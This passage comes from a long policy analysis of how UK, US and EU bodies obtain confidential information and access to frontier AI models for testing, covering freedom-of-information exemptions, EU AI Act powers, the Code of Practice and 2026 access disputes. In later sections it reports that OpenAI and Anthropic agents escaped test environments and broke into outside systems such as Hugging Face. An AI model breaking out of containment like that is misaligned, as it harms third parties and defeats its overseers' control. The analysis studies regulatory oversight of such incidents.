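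Scale's agreement with the US centre is a CRADA, according to FedScoop. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, and NIST did not announce whether they offer the same protection as a CRADA. Any difference could matter to a developer, because the release of a report that its safeguards had failed might embarrass it more than the release of a design document.

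American protection also has limits, even under a CRADA. The Freedom of Information Act does not let agencies use its exemptions to withhold information from Congress. The exemptions apply to requests from the public, so they do not prevent one federal agency from passing a document to another.

In Britain, the official handling the journalist's request would probably look first at section 41 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000. It exempts information that the authority received from someone else if that person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. The Act does not require officials to weigh this exemption against the public interest, but a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether the breach was justified. Section 41 should cover the filter document but would not normally cover the institute's own findings.

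The institute could withhold those findings under section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm commercial interests. Officials must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger. National security exemptions could also apply, and the one for material from bodies such as GCHQ does not require officials to weigh the public interest. A journalist can appeal a refusal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, so the institute cannot promise a developer that the refusal will stand.

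British criminal law gives companies only partial protection against leaks. The National Security Act 2023 makes the unauthorised disclosure of a trade secret a crime if it is done on behalf of a foreign power. If an official gave a trade secret to a domestic competitor, the company might have to rely on other offences, disciplinary action or a civil claim.

If someone requested company information from the European Commission, it would have to consider both the EU's rules on access to documents and Article 78 of the AI Act. Under the access rules, it must refuse if releasing the documents would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may ask only for data that is strictly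 necessary. They must secure it against cyber-attacks and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

On paper, Article 78's duties to limit and delete data go further than the British and American exemptions, which mainly concern disclosure. But the article does not prevent authorities from exchanging information with one another or issuing warnings, and it leaves duties under national criminal law in place. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. Article 78 also refers to the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which protect some disclosures by journalists and whistleblowers.

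### Who inside government can see and use them

A company may worry more about its secrets reaching other government officials than reaching journalists. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which evaluators from other agencies may join the US centre's tests. When they join, more people learn the developer's weaknesses, and some of them may work for an agency that buys AI models, uses them for espionage or advises on export controls.

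In its executive order of June 2026, the White House recognised some of these concerns and called for "appropriate" rules on insider risk, nondisclosure and the use of what developers provide, but it did not set out what the rules should contain. Rules on use could matter most, because they could stop an agency that learns of a weakness in a test from exploiting it for another purpose. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets an agency misused would need to rely on its own agreement or on another law.

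The public may want testers to pass on some of what they learn. If testers find that a model could help someone attack a power station, they should be able to tell the people who protect power stations. A rule that kept every result inside the testing team would reassure companies but make the tests much less useful. A better rule would specify who can receive a dangerous finding and what they can do with it.

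Article 78 protects a provider's secrets from disclosure, but it does not stop the AI Office from using them to show that the provider broke the law. A provider that answers openly may therefore help the office build a case against it. UK AISI and the US centre cannot bring such a case, so the risk of sharing secrets with them depends on what they pass to officials who have powers over the company.

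Testing can also create evidence against a company, even if officials never pass the results to one another. Once testers have told the company about a serious weakness, it can no longer claim that it did not know. If it leaves the weakness in place and someone is hurt, a court may order it to produce the testers' report. Confidentiality law may limit who can read the report during the case, but it will not necessarily keep the report out of evidence. A private evaluator's report creates the same risk, so the risk is not specific to government testing.

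Governments can also lose secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, including information that applicants had provided to get security clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. It adds that companies taking part in the new American framework may face more probing questions about how they built, trained and tested their models. Answers that are more useful to the government would also be more valuable to thieves.

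Private evaluators carry different risks. In general, journalists cannot use freedom-of-information law to get documents from a private group such as METR, and METR has no sister agency with power over exports. A developer can also sue it for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. However, a small organisation may be easier for a foreign intelligence service to penetrate, and it lacks its own classified network. A government body is therefore better placed to protect secrets when the main danger is espionage, but a company that mainly fears what officials will do with its information may feel safer with a private tester.

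### Terms that outsiders cannot read

A well-written agreement could deal with many of these problems. It could name the officials who may see a document, forbid them to use it for enforcement, set a date for deleting it, and require a warning to the company before anyone passes it on. In their September 2025 accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic listed much of what they had shared with the two institutes, but neither described such terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with the two companies also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

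The newer American framework is no easier to assess. Three people familiar with the discussions said that only participating companies would receive its details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). These companies may therefore have clear written protections that nobody else can see. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

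OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the US centre under their renegotiated agreements. Without access to the terms, outsiders can't tell how much of that cooperation came from trust in how the government handles secrets and how much came from political pressure.

Testers could rely less on confidentiality terms by collecting fewer secrets. In March 2026 the US centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods worked on frontier models, an agency could learn a test's result without holding the model or the documents behind it. It would then have less to leak or pass on, although the result itself could still be sensitive.

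## Legal powers to demand information and access

A regulator that can order a company to hand over documents can get them without first winning the company's trust. The AI Act formally gives most of its powers over providers of general-purpose models to the European Commission, which exercises them through its AI Office. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it has its headquarters.

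The EU AI Act's duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Article 53 requires providers to document their models and have a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. For models already on the market before August 2025, the Commission says the Act starts to apply in August 2027.

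The AI Office prefers to begin with talks and use its formal powers only where talks fall short. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers the office's "first tool of choice". A provider that answers questions readily may never receive a formal demand, so counts of legal requests may understate how much the office learns.

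### Requests for information

A formal inquiry usually starts with a request under Article 91. The official text (European Commission, *Article 91*) allows the Commission to ask for the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to check whether a provider complies with the Act. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach first.

The request must name its legal basis and purpose, list the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider can use these details to object that a question has nothing to do with compliance. It can also ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

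People outside the Commission can also prompt a request. A business that builds someone else's model into its own product can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint may lead to a formal request. The Act's scientific panel, made up of up to 60 independent experts selected by the Commission, can ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs for its work.

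In competition cases, the Commission can send a company either a simple request for information, which the company may leave unanswered without penalty, or a request by decision, which it must answer. The Commission can fine the company for a misleading reply to either. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can use the same two kinds of request for certain AI systems (finished products with a model inside) that it supervises directly.

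Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not make this distinction. Under it, the provider "shall supply" the information, and the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with a request, whatever its form, so a provider that treated an informal-looking letter as optional would be taking a considerable risk. The form may still matter in court, because a company can ask the EU's judges to annul a formal decision and may find it harder to challenge a letter.

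Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to answer questions, but only about compliance with the Act. UK AISI can ask about anything that interests its researchers, although the developer may decline to answer.

### Evaluating the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for testing a general-purpose model itself. The office can do so if the answers it received under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks across the EU, without first requesting documents. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, where the EU's member states sit, before testing.

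The scientific panel can prompt an evaluation by sending the office a "qualified alert", a warning that a model may pose a concrete risk in the EU. The panel cannot order an evaluation, and the office can start one without an alert. The Commission may appoint panel members or other outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model through an application programming interface (API) or through other technical means, "including source code". An API alone would give black-box access, meaning that testers' software could only send inputs to the model and collect its outputs. Source code can show how a company trains and runs its model, but running the model also requires the weights.

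The detailed rules go much further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, lists weights, the servers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the system while it is running. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. That would be AL3 in Charnock and colleagues' terms, the level they regard as experimental.

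A provider might argue that the rules go beyond the Act, because Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The Commission could answer that "further appropriate technical means" covers weights too. Either way, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights if it only wanted to check how often a model refuses dangerous requests.

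The rules also address ways a provider could grant access but still obstruct a test. The Commission specifies in its decision what access it wants and by when, and it can set a minimum speed and volume of use. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the testers' activity, so that the provider cannot learn the test questions.

When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider. It must also look at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not automatically exclude people who have worked with developers, though the best-qualified candidates may often look the least independent. A provider can object that an expert does not meet the Act's criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment.

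The Commission can fine a provider that does not give access. The Act does not let officials take the model by force, so a provider that preferred the fine could still keep them out, at least for a time.

### Corrective measures and fines

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to take steps to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict supply of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

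For systemic risk, the Commission can request safety improvements only on the basis of an evaluation under Article 92, so a worrying document would not be enough without testing. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A provider can also offer its own remedies during a dialogue with the AI Office, and the Commission can make these commitments binding and take no further action.

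The implementing regulation lets the Commission order temporary measures in an emergency, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but it needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. UK AISI and the US centre have no similar power.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows a fine if a provider, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the relevant rules, fails to answer a request or answers it misleadingly, ignores a corrective measure, or withholds access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover is above €500 million.

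| Worldwide turnover in the previous year | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

The maximum fine is therefore proportionally heavier for a small developer. A company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its annual turnover. But basing fines on the previous year's turnover favours companies that are growing fast. If a company's turnover triples in a year, a maximum fine amounts to only 1% of its current turnover. Such a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a profitable model. An order to withdraw the model from the EU would be a greater threat.

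The actual fine may be far below the maximum. The Commission must weigh how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and must take account of commitments the provider has made. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which regulators use to charge a company more for each day it continues to refuse. But it sets no rate for them, so their role is unclear.

Providers have substantial rights before they have to pay a fine. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can then see the documents cited in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, except for the Commission's internal papers and some other confidential material, but they must promise not to show it to the provider. A recital reproduced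 by Springlex (2024) also refers to the general procedural rights in EU product law.

A provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. These protections make the process fairer but slow compared with the few weeks in which most pre-release testing happens.

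### Do the powers reach a model in testing?

The Act may not give the Commission the right to examine a model before release, which is when the British and American bodies do much of their testing. The question became urgent in 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies and that it was unclear whether the Act covered such escapes. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers argued the Act's research exemption covered testing.

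*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out provisions that lawyers could cite to argue that the Act does not cover general-purpose models before they are on the market. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market" such models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, states that providers' duties should apply once their models are on the market.

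Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, reads this as covering experiments, the main training run and later improvements to the model. If an unreleased model is not yet a "general-purpose AI model" in the legal sense, the AI Office cannot evaluate it under Article 92.

The European Commission takes a broader view of when its rules matter in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties began. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes the guidelines as placing the start of a model's lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first stage of training. The law firm Freshfields connects this with the Act's recitals, which expect providers to assess systemic risks and protect models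 against cyber-attacks throughout the lifecycle. Providers could hardly do this if their duties began only at launch.

The guidelines may matter most for updates. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission treats everything the original provider builds on the same large training run as one model, including after launch. On this reading, if a company releases a model in March and trains it further for a new version in September, the Commission could ask about the new version in August because it belongs to a model already on the market. This would not apply to a model from a new training run.

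The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission when they know that they are developing a model with systemic risk. This duty, at least, only makes sense before release. The lawyers can accept this and still object, because telling an authority that a model exists is different from letting it test the model.

A reading between these two positions is that the lifecycle duties could apply only to models that eventually reach the market, but cover everything the provider did while developing them. After launch, the Commission could demand the records of pre-release tests and fine a provider that had been careless during them. This fits the wording of the Act better than a general right to inspect unreleased models, and it gives providers a reason to behave well during testing. But the Commission would get no access to the model before launch, so this would not help officials who want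 to find a danger before the public can use the model.

The Commission nevertheless seems willing to press its broader view. Constantin reports that, in information requests sent since August 2026, the Commission has asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A provider with other models on the market would find it hard to refuse such a question altogether, because the answer may also show how well it protects those models.

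The research exemption also may not cover the escapes, because Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside someone else's network is plainly outside the laboratory. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, so a court could decide either way.

### Models that only the company uses

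Developers often use a model themselves before anyone else can. Pistillo points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Staff may use an unreleased model to write software or help train its successor. These uses go beyond testing, so the exemption for testing less clearly applies.

His most persuasive argument relies on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model becomes part of an AI system once a company gives it the tools and permissions to work as an agent. According to one recital, a model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for "own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff an agent built on its own model might therefore place that model on the market without selling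 it to anyone.

The same recital exempts purely internal processes. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) applies this exception only if the process is not essential to a product or service for others, does not affect people's rights and does not involve a model with systemic risk. A frontier model would fail the last condition.

Pistillo also warns that if the Act left out internal use of general-purpose models, it could apply to a company's weaker, specialised systems but not to its most capable and possibly most dangerous ones. He thinks a separate exemption for scientific research would not change much, because it covers only models that a developer made and uses solely for science. A general-purpose model that also writes marketing copy would not qualify.

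The phrase "own use in the Union" seriously limits these arguments, because American companies could keep a new model on the computers of their Californian staff. Pistillo considers the question open and accepts that research, testing and development before any deployment probably fall outside the Act. His reading follows the text closely, but no court has confirmed it, and his employer could benefit if more models came under the law.

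Even if the Commission won completely, it might not get early access. The AI Office would have to learn that the model exists, consult the AI Board, draft a decision with reasons and give the provider time to comply. UK AISI and Apollo had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and the office could easily spend that long preparing its request. Its legal powers are better suited to examining a model thoroughly after release than to getting access beforehand.

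### What the Code of Practice adds before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs and follows the Code can expect the AI Office to accept this as evidence that it complies with the Act, while others must show compliance some other way.

The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to develop or release it only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must write down in advance how much risk they will accept, so that they cannot quietly lower their standards when a launch is near. But each company chooses its own limit, a weakness British MPs also found in companies' own safety policies.

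Before releasing a new model, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report that describes the model, the company's tests and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators. Pistillo highlights a less obvious requirement that the company describe how it has used the model, including to develop or test other models. He also highlights that it must outline the methods it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. An official could learn more about a company's plans from these passages than from a short test of the finished product.

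The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the provider is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, when the public may already have the model. The office does not approve the model, and the provider does not have to wait for its reaction.

The report also provides the AI Office with documents but no chance to test the model. The Code leaves outside testing to independent evaluators whom the provider selects, and it does not reserve a place among them for the AI Office. Signatories should give these evaluators "appropriate" access, usually for at least 20 business days. A private organisation such as Apollo could therefore spend a month with an unreleased model while the AI Office waits for the report.

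Two exceptions weaken the commitment to outside testing. A provider can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements. The provider shows this by comparing the two models' test results and design, and usually no one else knows enough about both models to do so. A provider can also skip outside testing if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This will sometimes happen, because the market is small and the work requires rare skills.

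Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the major Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not signed by January 2026. Developers that did not sign are still subject to the Act if they supply models in the EU, but the AI Office may have to formally request information from them that signatories have promised to send.

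### Compulsory rules outside the EU

Other governments have also made developers report to them, though seldom with a right to test the model.

| Rule | When the duty applies | What the state receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly once a model is on the EU market; earlier application is in dispute | Documents, and the model if the Commission demands access |
| US executive order, October 2023 to January 2025 | While a company was training a very large model or planning to | Documents |
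| California's Senate Bill 53, from January 2026 | At release, after serious incidents and during internal use | Documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | While a company runs a safety programme for its models, and after incidents | Documents |
| China's rules on generative AI, from August 2023 | Before a service opens to the public | Documents, and use of the service for tests |

President Biden's order required companies to tell the federal government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They also had to describe how they protected the weights and report the results of their safety tests. The government relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reports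 every three months, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

The US reporting duty applied to developers earlier than the AI Act clearly does, because it depended on training rather than sale. A company could not delay its report by not releasing the model. But the order did not require the company to give officials access to the model. The US AI Safety Institute still needed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access while the reporting duty was in force.

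California has brought back part of the federal approach. Under Senate Bill 53, the largest frontier developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Normally every three months, they must also send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of unreleased models. Pistillo contrasts this law, which explicitly mentions "internal use", with the AI Act, which does not. The summaries may contain little information, since the companies write them themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be well over a thousand times as high.

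New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks and must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state can order a developer to hand over a model for testing before release, so state officials know only what developers report unless they investigate.

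China comes closest to compulsory testing before public release. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits documents on its training data, blocked keywords and own tests. Officials can also test the service by asking it questions before they approve it. If they later inspect the company, it must explain its data and methods and give them technical help.

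The Chinese authorities therefore get documents and a form of black-box access, and they can hold up a launch. But they look mainly for political and other prohibited content, so a model that can help someone attack a computer network could pass. The rules also apply only to services for the public in China. A company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing it, as an American company may be able to do under the AI Act.

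## What the EU has obtained in practice

In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an early version of its Mythos model, the AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act. Its powers over model providers began on 2 August. Until then, it could only ask providers for access to a model. UK AISI is always limited to such requests.

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its findings six days after the announcement. A month later, the AI Office still had no access. Neither body could compel Anthropic to grant access that spring, so existing powers cannot explain the difference. However, the powers the AI Office was about to receive may have mattered.

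### Asking for Mythos

Some of the AI Office's own officials doubted that it was ready for a model like this. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* cites an April Politico report that officials thought the office had too few staff and too little authority within the EU to respond to a major crisis.

On 6 May the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not given the office access to Mythos. She said its analysis of the model had nevertheless shown "significant capabilities". Without access, the office presumably relied on what Anthropic and others had published about the model, and it could not check those results itself.

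In the same week, Anthropic declined an invitation, reportedly made at short notice, to discuss the model's cyber risks with members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask for access to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to the model. ENISA would be the first EU agency to get Mythos, people familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).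 Anthropic may have been preparing the offer before the planned visit, because it came so soon afterwards.

*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that ENISA and other European authorities had obtained restricted access by 7 July, after "intense lobbying by Brussels". It does not name the other authorities.

### Access for defence and access for evaluation

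ENISA's access was for defending networks, so it did not give the EU what UK AISI had as an evaluator. A defender uses a model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. An evaluator studies the model itself, often with a helpful-only version and internal test results that a defender doesn't need.

Press reports tend to conflate access for evaluating models with access for using them in cyber defence. Bloomberg Law described Glasswing as a way for important organisations to "test Mythos capabilities", which could easily mean evaluation. But the Commission's July plan on AI and cybersecurity was mainly about defence. It promised a blueprint to help public authorities and companies get models with advanced cyber capabilities, because the Commission thought developers often chose the first recipients opaquely.

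OpenAI's offer to the Commission was also about defence. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit gaps in cyber defences. OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Osborne said the aim was to ensure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". LaCasse's article describes an offer and continuing talks, although its headline says that OpenAI "grants" access.

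| Body | Model | What it received or was seeking | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos Preview | Access for safety testing, with results published in April | Evaluation |
| AI Office | Mythos Preview | Talks, but no access by 6 May | Evaluation and supervision |
| ENISA | Mythos | An offer in late May and restricted access by 7 July | Cyber defence |
| European Commission | A new OpenAI model with cyber skills | An offer in May, with talks under way | Cyber defence |

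OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous with access. Its main rival was facing public criticism in Brussels for withholding a model, and a utility that tries a model to protect its network may later pay for it. A company gains less commercially from letting a regulator test its model.

Lacking access to Mythos was also less serious for defence than for evaluation. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's committee that companies were already successfully repairing weaknesses with less sophisticated models. Evaluators cannot use a weaker model instead, because testing it would not show what Mythos can do.

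ENISA could still have helped the AI Office indirectly. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, ENISA supports DG Connect, the Commission department that contains the office, so its staff might have told colleagues there what they had seen the model do. That would have been useful, but much less so than letting the AI Office design and run its own tests.

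### Why Britain got the model first

Bertuzzi writes that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, favoured evaluations with UK AISI because it has no regulatory power. The AI Office had no enforcement powers in April either, but it would have them by August and might then use what it had learned in the spring.

Anthropic's choice of ENISA fits this explanation, because ENISA, the first EU agency to get the model, cannot fine Anthropic under the AI Act. But ENISA was also the natural choice for a cyber defence programme, so the offer would make sense even if Anthropic were not worried about regulators.

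UK AISI's track record is another plausible explanation. By April 2026 the institute had been testing Anthropic's models for almost two years, and Anthropic had rebuilt part of its safeguards in response to one of the attacks that British and American testers found. Anthropic knew roughly what the institute would do with a new model and what it would get in return. It probably had much less experience with the AI Office as a tester.

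Staff numbers explain less. Pisonero Hernández cites a written answer in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. UK AISI had about a hundred employees. The US centre receives unreleased models with less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so a unit of 40 should have been large enough to run some tests.

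Anthropic may also have worried about leaks, since each additional recipient increased the risk that attackers would get the model. The EU has 27 member states, and the Commission must consult their representatives on the AI Board before a formal evaluation. Still, Anthropic was willing to give ENISA the model by the end of May, so it evidently considered at least one EU institution secure enough, although it may have wanted time to agree on precautions.

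The US government could stop foreign access. In June, its national security order led Anthropic to cut off access to two models. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). But before that order, UK AISI already had Mythos Preview and Anthropic had made its offer to ENISA. If American officials opposed European access in the spring, they did not block it completely. They may have been less concerned about British access because Britain is a close intelligence partner.

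One case cannot separate these explanations, because UK AISI was a skilled tester, a familiar partner and a body without regulatory power. A better test would be a regulator with an equally good technical record, or a new testing body with no record and no powers.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office began using its powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it received them. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and so was well placed to know, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which seems too late. Borak (2026) had already reported by 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

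The AI Office had not obtained everything it wanted through informal contacts. In March, one of its officials said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies were hesitant even about the training data summary that the Act requires.

Mondaq divides the August requests into two sets. The first, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It covered how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, used independent evaluators, and monitored models already on the market.

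The second set of requests, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. The chance to avoid such a request gave companies a practical reason to talk to the office early.

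Other accounts divide the requests differently. Mätzler describes a single request with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them build frontier models.

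The AI Office can learn about pre-release testing indirectly through its questions about independent evaluators. It may not be entitled to test an unreleased model itself, but after release it can ask several companies who tested theirs and compare the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. However, the detailed commitment to outside testing is in the voluntary Code of Practice, so a company that hasn't signed the Code might dispute that obligation.

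Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq calls them legally binding. A company that did not want to reply might have argued that the title made a reply optional, as it would in EU competition law.

Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies had replied by 9 November and that the AI Office was analysing their answers. If the Mondaq account of the second set of requests is right, those who replied included companies that had previously avoided even informal talks. A voluntary tester has no comparable way to get answers from unwilling companies.

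The replies are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the office learned. A company may answer every question and still reveal little beyond its published safety reports. The number of replies shows that companies took the requests seriously, but not how open they were.

### Questions about the agents that escaped

OpenAI and Anthropic faced a second round of questions because of break-ins that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Its testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a supposedly simulated environment, leaving it connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

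Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Constantin writes, citing Euronews, that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand for information on 9 October. The Act's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control of models on the same day, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

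The office may have wanted facts that the documents left out. It may also have wanted answers backed by the threat of a fine, which gives a company more reason to check what it writes and its lawyers more reason to supervise the writing.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. It asked how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had since changed their practices. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires, but that the reports did not give it full information. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

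A mandatory reporting system is not working well when the regulator has to learn about incidents from newspapers. That does not prove that the companies hid anything. Virkkunen said that these two companies and others sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, stronger legal demands will not be enough, because a company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed.

KultureGeek reports that the AI Office received the replies on 24 November, 18 days after it sent the more specific questions. That is quick for a regulator and soon enough to help investigate an accident, but it would often be too late to influence a launch.

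In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. People familiar with the plans said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission could punish careless testing even though the Act exempts some research activities.

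A Commission official had described a narrower position in October, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls even this a broad interpretation that could lead to a legal fight.

If, as the official indicated, the Commission does not apply the Act to a model that stays in its test environment, it cannot use the Act to demand access to that model before release. Yet the Commission had said in July that the AI Office would work with specialised evaluators to assess the most advanced models before they reached the EU market, and in October Virkkunen said that the rules covered a model's whole lifecycle. The office could reconcile these statements by relying on developers' voluntary cooperation for tests before release,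 as UK AISI does.

### No demand for a model by December

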